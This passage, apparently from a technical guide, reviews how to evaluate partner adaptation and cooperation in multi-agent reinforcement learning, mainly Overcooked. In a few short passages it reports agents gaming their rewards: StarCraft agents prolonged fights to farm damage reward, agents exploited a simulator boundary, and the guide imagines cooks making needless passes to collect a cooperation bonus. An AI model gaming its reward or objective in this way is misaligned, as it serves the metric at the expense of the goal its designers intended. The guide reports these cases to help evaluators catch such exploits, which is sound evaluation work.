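Even a perfect team needs time to make its first soup. Suppose each soup is worth 20 points, and the best response serves its first at step 48 and another every 32 steps, which makes 12 soups in 400 steps. It averages 0.6 points per step over the episode, but by step 200 it has earned 100 points, not the 120 that a constant rate would give. An evaluator who assumed a constant rate would therefore add 20 points to every agent's regret at step 200 that even the best response can't avoid. Comparing the agent's cumulative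 return with the best response's at each step removes this error.

After a partner swap, the best response should start from the kitchen exactly as the old team left it, including any half-filled pots. It should also have been trained on such situations, since ordinary self-play agents can fail in unfamiliar ones even when their partner isn't the cause. A new layout can also slow an agent down, whoever its partner is. One track of *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* changes the teammates and the kitchen together, so a slow start could be due to either change. In one pair of kitchens, for example, the pot and the serving area swap ends.

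Rewards in Overcooked are also sparse. A 50-step window contains one or two of the best response's soups, so in a single episode the measured rate jumps between 0.4 and 0.8 points per step even when the team works at a constant pace. An adaptation curve therefore needs extra episodes with the same partner, even though they add little precision to an overall mean. Counting smaller events, such as onions put in pots, makes the curve smoother, but those events don't always lead to a soup.

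A late rise in return may also come from the partner. People learn during a session, and so may an artificial partner with a memory, even if its weights are fixed. A scripted partner that ignores the agent's past actions rules this out. If the partners are people, an evaluator can have each person also play with an agent that never adapts. Any improvement in those games comes from the person, so returns with the adaptive agent must rise by more than that to show that the agent adapted.

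Finally, the evaluator can interfere with the agent's memory. If erasing it halfway through an episode makes the reward rate fall and then climb again, the agent was using something it had remembered. But that may have been the current recipe or the location of the plates rather than information about the partner. For a sharper test, the evaluator can replace the agent's memory with one saved from another episode, sometimes with the same partner and sometimes with a different one. Both replacements are equally out of date about the kitchen, so if the agent does worse with the memory of a different partner, it was relying on what it knew about its own. Hand-written tests can check memory in single situations.

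### OvercookedV2's protocol-formation layouts

Gessler and colleagues designed two OvercookedV2 layouts, Test Time Simple and Test Time Wide, in which partners who have never met can succeed only by agreeing on a code during play. One cook can see which of two recipes the customer wants, and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can signal by moving about or by putting an ingredient on a counter, but neither signal has a fixed meaning. A correct delivery earns 20 points and shows both cooks a confirmation. A wrong delivery loses 20 points, and the game draws a new recipe only after a correct one.

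An ideal newcomer would need only one delivery to learn a consistent code. She has to guess the first recipe, so that delivery is worth 0 points on average. Because there are only two recipes, she can work out from the result what both signals mean, whether or not she guessed right. She can get every later delivery right, so $n$ deliveries earn $20(n-1)$ points on average.

Gessler and colleagues tested ten seeds each of four training methods, with 500 episodes per pairing. The agents' memory reset after every episode, so they could adapt only within a single episode.

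| Method | Simple, self-play | Simple, cross-play | Wide, self-play | Wide, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Self-play from varied start states | 161 | −55 | 137 | −12 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| FCP | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |

The best cross-play result, 23, is equivalent to about one more correct delivery than wrong ones. Scores near zero are harder to interpret because a team can earn 0 by delivering nothing, by guessing throughout, or by making several mistakes and then learning the code. In recordings of ordinary self-play agents with unfamiliar partners, some agents stopped moving and others kept delivering the wrong recipe, which suggests that they weren't learning. But the paper gives only episode means. The share of correct deliveries at the first attempt, the second attempt and so on would show directly whether any agents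 learned from the feedback.

High scores need the same check. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies for OvercookedV2 and instructed them to maximise only the self-play return. If programs from separate runs score well together, they may be working out each other's code from the feedback, or they may all have chosen the same obvious code and not had to adapt. Pairing each program with a partner that uses the opposite code would show which explanation is right.

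### Swapping the partner halfway through

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent Overcooked agents with partners that varied in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it had an extra action that told its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it scored best if it found out what its partner was good at. It got no reward for finding this out beyond the points for soup.

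In the swap test, the agent played 600-step episodes in three kitchens. Its first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and at step 300 a partner with the opposite abilities took over. Half of the training episodes had included a swap at a random time, so the agent had trained with swaps but couldn't predict their timing.

In all three kitchens, the rate of soup production rose again after the swap. The agent also changed its instructions. On average, it had its partner spend most of the time on ingredients before step 300 and on serving afterwards. The partners had no memory and couldn't learn, so the change must have come from the agent.

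This is good evidence of adaptation within an episode, but it doesn't show how quickly the agent adapted. The paper reports no recovery time in steps and no best-response curve for the new partner. It estimates the reward rate at each point from the 25 steps before and the 25 steps after, so near step 300 the curve mixes the two partners. It also has no swap curve for an agent without memory, which would show how much of the rise came from cooking resuming after the swap rather than from adaptation.

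The study did compare agents with and without memory when the partner stayed the same. In five kitchens, recurrent agents trained with varied partners outperformed both memoryless agents and recurrent agents trained with one partner. In another experiment, the agents could perceive only their own square and what they were holding. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners served 9.43 soups per episode, recurrent agents trained with one partner served 5.8, and memoryless agents served 1.08. We can learn little about partners from the memoryless agents' score, because a cook who can neither see the kitchen nor remember it will struggle with anyone. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative because both kinds of agent had memory.

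Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as play went on. Agents trained without the power to assign jobs gain little from knowing a partner's abilities, and the probes were much less accurate for them.

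Similarly, when the researchers made the agent itself faster, it learned to ignore its partner. An evaluator who finds no adaptation should therefore check whether adapting would have increased the return. If one fixed policy gets nearly the same return as the best response to each partner, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent is unable to adapt or has no reason to.

The evidence comes from one game, and for each kitchen the researchers trained five seeds and kept the one with the highest return. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but may be better than those of a typical run. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting memories between episodes, which is similar to the shuffling test, but leave it for future work.

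### Choosing a strategy by inferring the partner's type

Ni and colleagues took a more explicit approach with TBS, a method that sorts training partners into groups that play well together and trains a specialist for each group. During play, one network predicts the partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion, from everything it has seen so far. Other networks, one per group, predict the goal as if the partner belonged to that group. At every step, TBS uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network.

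They first tested it on a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob earns 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and scores 0 if he declines to guess. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, and Bob is paired with one whose code he doesn't know.

The game is simple enough that we can calculate how fast a perfect Bob would adapt. If each signal stands for a different number and all such codes are equally likely, Bob should decline in round 1, because a guess would be right only a quarter of the time. His expected score is 0.25 in round 2, 0.44 in round 3 and 0.67 in round 4. Once he has seen three different signals, he can work out the fourth. Over 16 rounds he scores about 13, three fewer than a Bob who already knew the code. The best fixed policy is to decline every time, which scores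 0.

With few training partners, TBS did about as well as a single agent trained with all of them. With more partners, TBS did better, and Ni and colleagues conclude that the single agent had settled on a static compromise. They report the average score, but a score by round would have tested that explanation directly, because a static agent would do equally well in rounds 2 and 16.

The Overcooked experiments used seven layouts, 400-step episodes, ten training partners and ten test partners. With the whole kitchen visible, TBS matched or beat the single agent in six layouts, and with a restricted view it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the number of training partners increased from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more.

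Two further experiments come closer to testing adaptation. In one, TBS could change specialists only every $n$ steps, with $n$ between 1 and 400. Scores generally fell as $n$ grew. At $n = 400$, TBS has to choose before seeing the partner act, so this setting is close to no adaptation. The other limited how many recent steps TBS used to compare the groups, and longer windows generally gave better scores. Limiting the window is a weaker test than erasing the memory, because the prediction networks are recurrent and still carry information from earlier steps.

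Longer windows probably helped because these partners followed one policy throughout. When a partner changes strategy, old evidence becomes misleading, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter window might then be better, though they didn't test this with a partner swap. Their test partners were also trained with the same method as the practice partners. Their confidence intervals cover variation between evaluation runs but not between training runs.

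### Several episodes with one partner

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, score an agent on its total reward over $N$ consecutive episodes with the same partner:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} r_{n,t}\right]$$

where $T_n$ is the length of episode $n$ and $r_{n,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of that episode. The best strategy depends on $N$. With only one or two episodes, an agent should settle for something that works tolerably well. With many, it can afford to lose points early on while it finds out what the partner wants.

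In Ma and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the agent prepares dishes and passes them over a counter to a partner who serves them. The partner touches only the ingredients and dishes of one favourite recipe out of nine. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so the agent has to leave its work to see what the partner is doing there. During training, their agent, PACE, earned an extra reward for behaving in ways that revealed which partner it had.

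PACE averaged a success rate of 0.553 over five episodes with each of nine test partners. Five other methods scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and a best response designed for each partner scored 1.0. When PACE was trained without the extra reward, its score fell to 0.173 because it stopped going to look. One of the five other methods was a recurrent agent that could remember earlier episodes, so memory alone does not guarantee that an agent will adapt.

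Ma and colleagues also ran ten episodes in which a new partner took over after the fifth, without telling the agent. When PACE detected a change in its rewards, it cleared its memory and started exploring again. Its success rate averaged 0.435, compared with 0.553 without the swap. They call this drop small, but that may understate it. If the first five episodes still averaged 0.553, the last five must have averaged about 0.32. The recurrent agent scored 0.120 with the swap and 0.111 without it, as one would expect from an agent that plays the same way with every partner.

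These results come from only three training seeds. The test partners also drew their favourites from the same nine recipes as the training partners, so PACE mostly had to recognise a familiar kind of partner, which is easier than learning to work with a new kind.

### Few-shot coordination in Hanabi

Few-shot coordination means improving with an unfamiliar partner over a small number of games. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, proposed a measure for it called adaptation regret:

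$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

Here $C_{ij}^t$ is the score of agent $i$ with partner $j$ in game $t$, $T$ is the number of games and $C_j^*$ is an upper bound on the score with that partner. The bound can be the perfect score of 25, the partner's best-response score or the partner's self-play score. Nekoei and colleagues used 25, which makes regret large with partners that could never reach 25. The choice of bound can't change how agents rank by mean regret, but it can change how they rank by interquartile mean, because different partners may be trimmed from the mean.

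Nekoei and colleagues warn that regret mixes the starting score with the speed of adaptation. Suppose one agent scores 20 in each of ten games. Another scores 10 in the first game, improves by 2 each game until it reaches 24, and then scores 25 in the last two. The first agent has a regret of 50 and the second 64, although only the second adapted. Reporting the first and last scores beside the regret shows which agent improved.

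In these experiments, agents adapted by continuing to train with a partner whose policy stayed fixed. The test partners came in three sets of five. All were strong players, but the sets differed in how badly their members played with one another. The agents needed millions of games to adapt well. Tuning the training settings helped, but no method adapted well to a set of partners in less than thousands of games, which is far too slow for a human partner. However, none of these agents had been trained to adapt quickly, so the result is mainly evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning.

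As with A and C, the ranking depended on when the test ended. With the most varied set of partners, plain self-play agents and agents trained by Off-Belief Learning started from the same score. The self-play agents were ahead after 20,000 games but behind after 200,000. With the other two sets, the Off-Belief Learning agents were also behind after 20,000 games, but they had started from a much lower score, so that comparison is weak evidence about how fast they adapted.

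Nekoei and colleagues plot one agent's progress with each partner separately, so readers can see which partners are hard to adapt to. But their main curves are averages over five partners, and the curves in the swap study by Mon-Williams and colleagues are averages for each kitchen. Nekoei, Ma, Mon-Williams, Ni and their colleagues tested only with artificial partners, so their results don't show how quickly an agent adapts to a person who is also adapting to it.

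## Checking whether the return came from coordination

Agent D from the first example earns 120 with every partner, the same as agent A, but it does all the work itself and ignores whatever its partner offers. This is a problem only if the evaluator wants to know whether D can work with a partner.

A strategy is unintended if it earns a high return without the ability the evaluator meant to test. The same behaviour can be unintended in one evaluation and fine in another, so it's best to write down the intended ability before looking at results. The description needs to be specific enough to check, such as "uses ingredients that a partner leaves on a counter" rather than "cooperates well".

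### Scoring without the intended ability

D is invented, but real agents also learn to work alone, as Minimax Return's agent did in Asymmetric Advantages.

In other teams, the partner earns most of the return while the agent does little. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They found that when one network controlled two agents, training could end with one agent active and the other idle. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, so the second learns to do nothing. In a two-player football team, for example, the weaker player may learn never to shoot.

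The lazy agent problem also appeared among agents with separate networks in Fetch, a game in which two players carry items from one end of a map to the other. It occurred on the hardest map, where a single corridor joins the ends. Agents that shared one network and knew their roles learned the task perfectly on that map. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

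The best-documented cases of other unintended strategies come from SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of one army, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced SMAC, defines the goal as winning as many battles as possible. But wins are rare early in training, so the designers also rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Extra rewards that guide learning towards a goal are called shaped rewards.

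Some enemy units in SMAC have shields that grow back. Agents that could have finished off such a unit instead let its shield recover and damaged it again, over and over, because each round earned more reward. SMAC's lead designer, Mikayel Samvelyan, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of this. In a battle of three units against five, the agents soon won almost every time. Later in training, their mean return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. A plot of the return alone would have shown steady progress. The remedy is to report the return alongside a measure of the goal itself that excludes shaped rewards, such as battles won or soups served.

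Agents can also exploit a fault in the simulator. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, recalls in the same collection that early agents trained without shaped rewards seemed to be learning well. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI had taken over and fought for them. The designers fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

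Tests of coordination might not catch either StarCraft exploit. A team may even need good coordination to keep an enemy alive while draining its shield. Watching recordings of high-scoring episodes is a better check for exploits like these.

### Policies that cannot see

A team can also succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. If a game always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results, at least one optimal joint policy depends only on the time step and the agent's identity, so each agent can play back a fixed list of moves.

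In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how far this applied to SMAC. They trained ordinary agents and "blind" agents with both QMIX and MAPPO. During play, the blind agents received only the time step and their own identity, so they couldn't see allies or enemies. On several maps, blind MAPPO agents won as often as agents that could see. On others they did worse but still won often. At least one method produced a good blind policy on all but four maps.

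SMACv2 replaces the fixed battles with random teams and starting positions. The blind agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps, including those where ordinary agents often won. This is strong evidence that agents must use their observations to do well in SMACv2.

If a blind policy succeeds on a test, the test doesn't require agents to react to what they observe, but other agents tested there may still have done so. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents trained together can learn to ignore their observations entirely, but that the same training methods produce agents that use them when the task requires it.

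The original Overcooked has the same weakness in self-play. Its rules are deterministic and episodes usually start from fixed positions, so two agents trained together could in principle repeat a memorized sequence of actions. An unfamiliar partner would normally disrupt that sequence.

An evaluator can record an agent's actions in a normal episode, then disturb later episodes, for example by making the partner wait three steps at the start. Suppose agent A normally earns 120 and still averages 110 after the disturbance, but replaying its recorded actions under the same disturbance earns only 20. A must then have been reacting to something in the episode. If A had also fallen to 20, it might have been repeating a memorized sequence, or it might have reacted badly to an unfamiliar situation.

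### Replacing the partner with an idle one

D may react to every pot and plate in the kitchen and still make no use of the other cook. The simplest way to check is to replace the partner with an agent that stands still for the whole episode and see what the tested agent earns alone. The evaluator then puts the idle agent in the tested agent's place to see what the partner earns alone.

Here are invented results for A and D with the same partner.

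| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and partner together | 120 | 120 |
| Agent with an idle partner | 60 | 120 |
| Partner with an idle body in the agent's place | 40 | 40 |
| Points lost without the partner | 60 | 0 |
| Points lost without the agent | 80 | 80 |
| Team return minus both solo returns | 20 | −40 |

A's team depended on an active partner for three of its six soups, since A loses half its return without one. D's return stays the same without an active partner, so its team gained nothing from the partner.

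Removing the agent doesn't distinguish A from D, because the return falls from 120 to 40 in both cases. This comparison is useful for finding an agent that relies on its partner to earn the return. If the partner had earned 120 alone, the agent would have contributed nothing.

The last row compares each team with two cooks who work separately. If neither cook affected the other, the team would earn the sum of their solo returns and the difference would be 0. A and its partner served one soup more than the sum of their solo totals. D and its partner served two fewer. The partner can make two soups alone, so the team served only as many as D would have served without it. D may have got in the partner's way, or the partner may have spent its time on offers that D ignored.

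A surplus of one soup is weak evidence of teamwork. Each cook may have ended its solo episode with a half-filled pot, and these two half-finished soups could account for the difference. Longer episodes would make these leftovers matter less. The surplus also doesn't show that A adapts to its partner. A may always leave the serving to someone else, which works only if the partner happens to serve.

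### When the idle body gets in the way

An idle partner still takes up a square. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the cooks in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit have only a single loop to walk around. An idle partner standing on the loop forces the other cook to go the long way round. In Blocked Corridor, an idle partner in the narrow passage can cut the kitchen in two.

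If the idle body stands in that passage and D's return falls from 120 to 0, D would seem to depend on its partner, although it has only lost its path to the serving counter. The evaluator can avoid this by placing the body in a corner that nobody needs and repeating the test with the body in several places, or by letting the body move when it is in the way. Models of human players in Overcooked also tend to stand still, and Carroll and colleagues dealt with this by forcing a random action on any agent that had been stuck for more than three steps.

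A may also never have encountered a partner that stands still. Its return of 60 might then come from confusion, like that of the agents Gessler and colleagues saw stalling, rather than from a need for help. To check, evaluators can train a best response to the idle partner. If that agent also earns 60, A does as well alone as could be expected. If it earns 120, much better solo play is possible in this kitchen, and recordings may show whether A stalled or was waiting for its partner to act.

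D's result is easier to interpret, since an agent that earns 120 with an idle partner didn't stall. The test is useless in Forced Coordination because every agent earns 0 with an idle partner.

### Does one agent's past predict the other's actions?

Statistical measures can look for influence between agents without replacing anyone. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, applied several to agents trained on 37 tasks, including Overcooked and Hanabi. One of them, directed action information, measures how much agent $i$'s past helps to predict agent $j$'s next action:

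$$\mathrm{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\left(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $A^j_t$ is agent $j$'s action at step $t$, and $\tau^i_{t-1}$ and $\tau^j_{t-1}$ are the two agents' histories of observations and actions before that step. $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much agent $i$'s history adds to a prediction of that action based on agent $j$'s own history, and is 0 if it adds nothing.

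Tessera and colleagues compared each value with the average after shuffling the agents' actions within episodes, which removes any real influence. They found influence over time in two of the five original Overcooked kitchens, in all 11 OvercookedV2 layouts and in Hanabi.

In the original kitchens, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so agent $j$'s own history already includes nearly everything its partner has done. The partner's history therefore adds little, even if agent $j$ reacts to every move, so the low figure doesn't show that the cooks ignored each other. The measure is more informative in games with hidden information.

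A high value is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. It can exceed the shuffled average by chance, and Tessera and colleagues made this more likely by taking the highest value across agents and training methods. They also warn that the measures show statistical dependence rather than cause. Two agents that play from memory can have closely related actions without either affecting the other.

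The same study compared agents with and without memory. Memory reliably improved the return in only 16 of the 37 tasks, and in none of the Overcooked or Hanabi tasks. A high return in those games is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembers and uses what its partner did earlier. For Hanabi, the result may reflect the two training methods more than the game, since neither produced agents that used memory well.

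### Constructive interdependence

Biswas and colleagues developed a more direct measure, constructive interdependence, for pairs of cooks like these. It uses a recording of the episode to count the times one agent's action enables a later action by the other and so helps reach the goal.

1. **Describe each action by its conditions and effects.** The evaluator writes down which facts must be true before the action, which become true and which stop being true. The notation comes from STRIPS, a planning system from 1971.

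2. **Match effects to conditions.** The software looks for an action by one agent whose effect is a condition of a later action by the other. It calls the first agent the giver and the second the receiver.

3. **Drop loops.** An exchange doesn't count if the giver later gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state.

4. **Drop exchanges that don't reach the goal.** The object has to end up in something that the team delivers.

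Formally, an action $a$ has conditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ and adds the facts $\mathrm{add}(a)$. An action $a_j$ by the giver and a later action $a_i$ by the receiver are interdependent if

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i)$$

Suppose two cooks in Counter Circuit pass an onion across the central counter.

| Step | Action | Must be true before | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cook 1 takes an onion from the dispenser | Cook 1's hands are empty | Cook 1 holds the onion |
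| 14 | Cook 1 puts it on the counter | Cook 1 holds the onion; the counter is empty | **The onion is on the counter**; cook 1's hands are empty |
| 20 | Cook 2 picks it up | **The onion is on the counter**; cook 2's hands are empty | Cook 2 holds the onion |
| 23 | Cook 2 puts it in the pot | Cook 2 holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |
| 70 | Cook 2 serves the soup | Cook 2 holds the soup | The soup is served |

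Cook 1's action at step 14 creates a condition that cook 2's action at step 20 requires, so the two actions match. The onion doesn't go back to cook 1, cook 2 hadn't held it before, and it ends up in a served soup. The exchange therefore counts as one constructive event.

(Strictly, the formula requires every effect of the first action to be a condition of the second, and cook 1's empty hands aren't. The published software accepts a match with any single effect, which is closer to the intended meaning.)

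If cook 2 had put the onion on another counter and left it there, the exchange would fail the goal test. If cook 2 had handed the onion straight back, the exchange would be a loop. If cook 1 had picked it up again without cook 2 touching it, there would be no exchange. D's partner could put ten onions on the counter, and D's count would still be 0 because D never picks one up.

The measure counts only the kinds of help that the evaluator's list of facts can describe, so it may miss cooperation such as stepping aside to let someone pass. Each new game also needs its own list. Biswas and colleagues wrote one for a search-and-rescue task in which, for example, a firefighter puts out a fire so that a nurse can treat a victim faster.

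### What the counts added to the returns

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. In Counter Circuit self-play, COLE and HSP both earned 120, but their teams worked very differently. COLE's team averaged 10.23 constructive events and HSP's averaged 1.82. At six soups per episode, that is 1.7 events per soup for COLE and 0.3 for HSP.

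An unused offer is an object that the person put down where the agent could have taken it, but that the agent didn't use.

| Agent | Return, Counter Circuit | Events | Unused offers | Return, Forced Coordination | Events | Unused offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
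| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between return and constructive events was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that return is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

The design of Forced Coordination almost guarantees a high correlation, which makes the 0.81 less informative. The cooks have to pass three onions and a dish over the counter for every soup, which makes four events. The results with people match this almost exactly. For instance, COLE's 56.9 points are 2.84 soups, which at four events each makes 11.4. If anything, 0.81 is lower than expected. The 0.19 from Counter Circuit is more useful because the cooks there could choose how to work.

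The percentages of unused offers probably exaggerate how often agents refused help. People sometimes put an object down only to free their hands, and some objects are still on the counter when time runs out. Even in Forced Coordination, where agents had to use what people passed them, about 40% of offers went unused. But the figures for Counter Circuit are 30 to 60 percentage points higher, which is hard to explain unless the agents often ignored real offers.

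A test with a scripted partner supports this. In Counter Circuit, the partner only put onions on the counter, and the agent had to cook and serve them. HSP and FCP used none of the onions and earned 0. COLE left 89% of them unused and earned 36, and MEP left 76% unused and earned 43. The failure would have been clear from the returns alone, because this partner couldn't make up for an agent that ignored it. The result doesn't show why HSP and FCP failed, since they may have stalled because they had rarely seen onions on counters.

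The paper has several inconsistencies. It gives the number of participants as 36 in some places and 31 in another, apparently because five people took part only in a pilot. MEP's figure for constructive events with the scripted partner is 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. The paper describes the task both as three soups within a time limit and as one soup in 60 seconds, yet the best teams with people earned 120, or six soups. It states that non-constructive exchanges always outnumbered constructive ones in Counter Circuit self-play, but COLE had 6.58 non-constructive and 10.23 constructive.

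The event count may also be unreliable. COLE earned a return of 200 in Forced Coordination self-play, which is ten soups and should require at least 40 events, but the paper reports 30.43. These problems don't overturn the large difference between the two kitchens, but small differences between agents deserve little weight.

### When working alone is the better choice

A low count isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks who each make their own soup may serve more than two who pass everything over a counter and wait for each other. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, give a simple way to estimate which is likely. For two cooks, the speed-up from having both do the whole job in parallel is

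$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the time that step $i$ takes. The factor $s_i$ is 2 if both cooks can do the step at once and 1 if only one can. In a roomy kitchen with plenty of pots, every $s_i$ is 2, so two independent cooks work twice as fast as one. If half the time goes on a step that only one cook can do at once, the speed-up falls to $1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33$. A second independent cook then adds much less, and dividing the job into roles is more likely to help.

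Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that as kitchens got larger, trained agents tended to settle into separate roles even where working independently should have been faster. A high count of constructive events can therefore come from an inefficient team.

People face the same trade-off. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) found that people without special training identified species more efficiently alone than in pairs, because they worked faster alone. Working with a specially trained partner made them more accurate.

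In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues consider passing onions over the counter more efficient than carrying them around, but passing fails if the other cook doesn't join in. An agent that doesn't know its partner may reasonably carry the onions instead, which is the safer option, like the 0.9 lever.

This defence doesn't work well for D. Its partner can earn 40 alone, so two cooks who kept out of each other's way might earn up to 160, and D's team earns 120. Comparing D with the best response to its partner would settle whether the defence holds. If the best response also earned 120, D would lose nothing by working alone, but if it earned 240, the team would lose six soups per episode because of how D plays. An evaluator who wants an agent that accepts help would fail D in either case, because D ignores every offer.

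### Using the measure as a reward

Biswas and colleagues also tried training agents to cooperate by adding the measure to the reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the game's own reward, $r_{\text{teaming}}$ counts constructive events and $\alpha$ was 0.3. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million steps with and without the bonus. With it, constructive events increased throughout training while task performance stayed about the same. Without it, they hardly increased.

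The trial shows that agents can learn to produce more of these events. It is weaker evidence that they became better partners, because it tracks their progress during training, not their play with new people. If passing onions had made the teams more efficient, we would also expect the task reward to rise.

Rewarding the measure gives agents a reason to exploit it, as the StarCraft agents did with enemy shields. Suppose both cooks stand next to the onion dispenser and the pot. One can put each onion on a counter for the other to pick up and cook. Every pass counts, because every onion ends up in a soup and none goes back, but no pass saves any time. The rule against loops only stops the cooks from passing the same onion back and forth for points. A small bonus limits the incentive to make unnecessary passes. If each event counts as one, four passes at $\alpha = 0.3$ add 1.2 points to a soup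 worth 20, so a team that slows down much to collect them will lose more than it gains.

The rule against loops can also exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues describe a nurse who hands over a medical kit to free her hands and later takes it back to treat a victim. They suggest labelling the kit as "passed temporarily" so that the exchange counts. But an agent that earns points for exchanges could then learn to hand over the kit even when it doesn't need its hands free.

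Dharna and colleagues advise distrusting any newly designed objective, even after extensive testing. An evaluator who trains agents with this bonus can no longer use the count as independent evidence of cooperation. The idle-partner test is still useful, but needless passing can make its results mislead evaluators too, because an agent that has learned to wait for onions on the counter will earn less when nobody puts them there. A better check is to compare how many soups the team makes with how many the best response makes with the same partner, since needless passes don't add soups.

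## Measuring conflicts, idle time and division of work

Counting constructive events shows how often agents help each other. An evaluator can also count how often teammates duplicate each other's work, block each other's way or stand idle while one of them does everything. Cardei and colleagues use the term "process diagnostics" for measures of how agents work together, and propose a procedure for choosing them.

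### Choosing what to count

1. Find the moments when the agents' choices depend on each other. In Overcooked, one such moment comes when a soup is almost ready and both cooks have empty hands, because only one of them needs to fetch a dish.
2. Count what happens at those moments and divide by the number of moments. Suppose both cooks fetch a dish for 3 of a team's 12 soups, a rate of 0.25. A slower team that does this for 2 of its 4 soups has fewer duplicates, but its rate is 0.5.
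3. Read the result beside the return. If two cooks rarely collide, they may be good at avoiding each other, or they may hardly be moving.

The diagnostics should cover four dimensions of coordination. The table lists examples from the three environments that Cardei and colleagues used, and its last column adds measures that would suit Overcooked.

| Dimension | Task allocation | Foraging | Warehouse | Overcooked |
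|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Several agents choose the same task | Failed attempts to load food | Blocked moves | Two dishes fetched for one soup |
| Coordinated task completion | Tasks completed per step | Food collected per step | Deliveries per step | Soups served per step |
| Participation and division of labour | Number of different tasks taken on | Each agent's share of successful loads | Variation in deliveries between agents | Each cook's share of useful actions |
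| Coordination efficiency | Agents idle after a conflict | Delay before a possible load | Steps per delivery | Steps spent waiting at a pot |

The dimensions overlap, and Cardei and colleagues advise against replacing the return with a single coordination score.

### A worked count

Their main environment, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), makes conflicts easy to count. Tasks are scattered over a grid, and each free agent chooses one, travels to it and works there for a fixed time before choosing again. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest agent gets it and the others lose a step.

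Let $n_t(j)$ be the number of agents that choose task $j$ at step $t$. The number of conflicts at that step is

$$K_t = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j) > 1]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. All but one of the agents in a conflict have to idle, so the number of idle agents is

$$F_t = \sum_j \max\left(n_t(j) - 1,\ 0\right)$$

An assignment opportunity is a step at which at least one agent chooses a task. If an episode has $D$ such steps, the average forced idle time at each of them is

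$$\bar{F} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_t F_t$$

The conflict rate is the same average with $K_t$ in place of $F_t$. Throughput is $\rho = M/H$, where $M$ is the number of tasks the team completes and $H$ is the episode length in steps.

In this invented episode, four agents complete six tasks in 30 steps.

| Step | Agents choosing | Tasks they choose | Conflicts | Agents forced to idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
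| 0 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |

The team had two conflicts in four opportunities, a rate of 0.5. Its agents lost three steps, so forced idle time was 0.75 steps per opportunity. The team completed six tasks in 30 steps, a throughput of 0.2 tasks per step.

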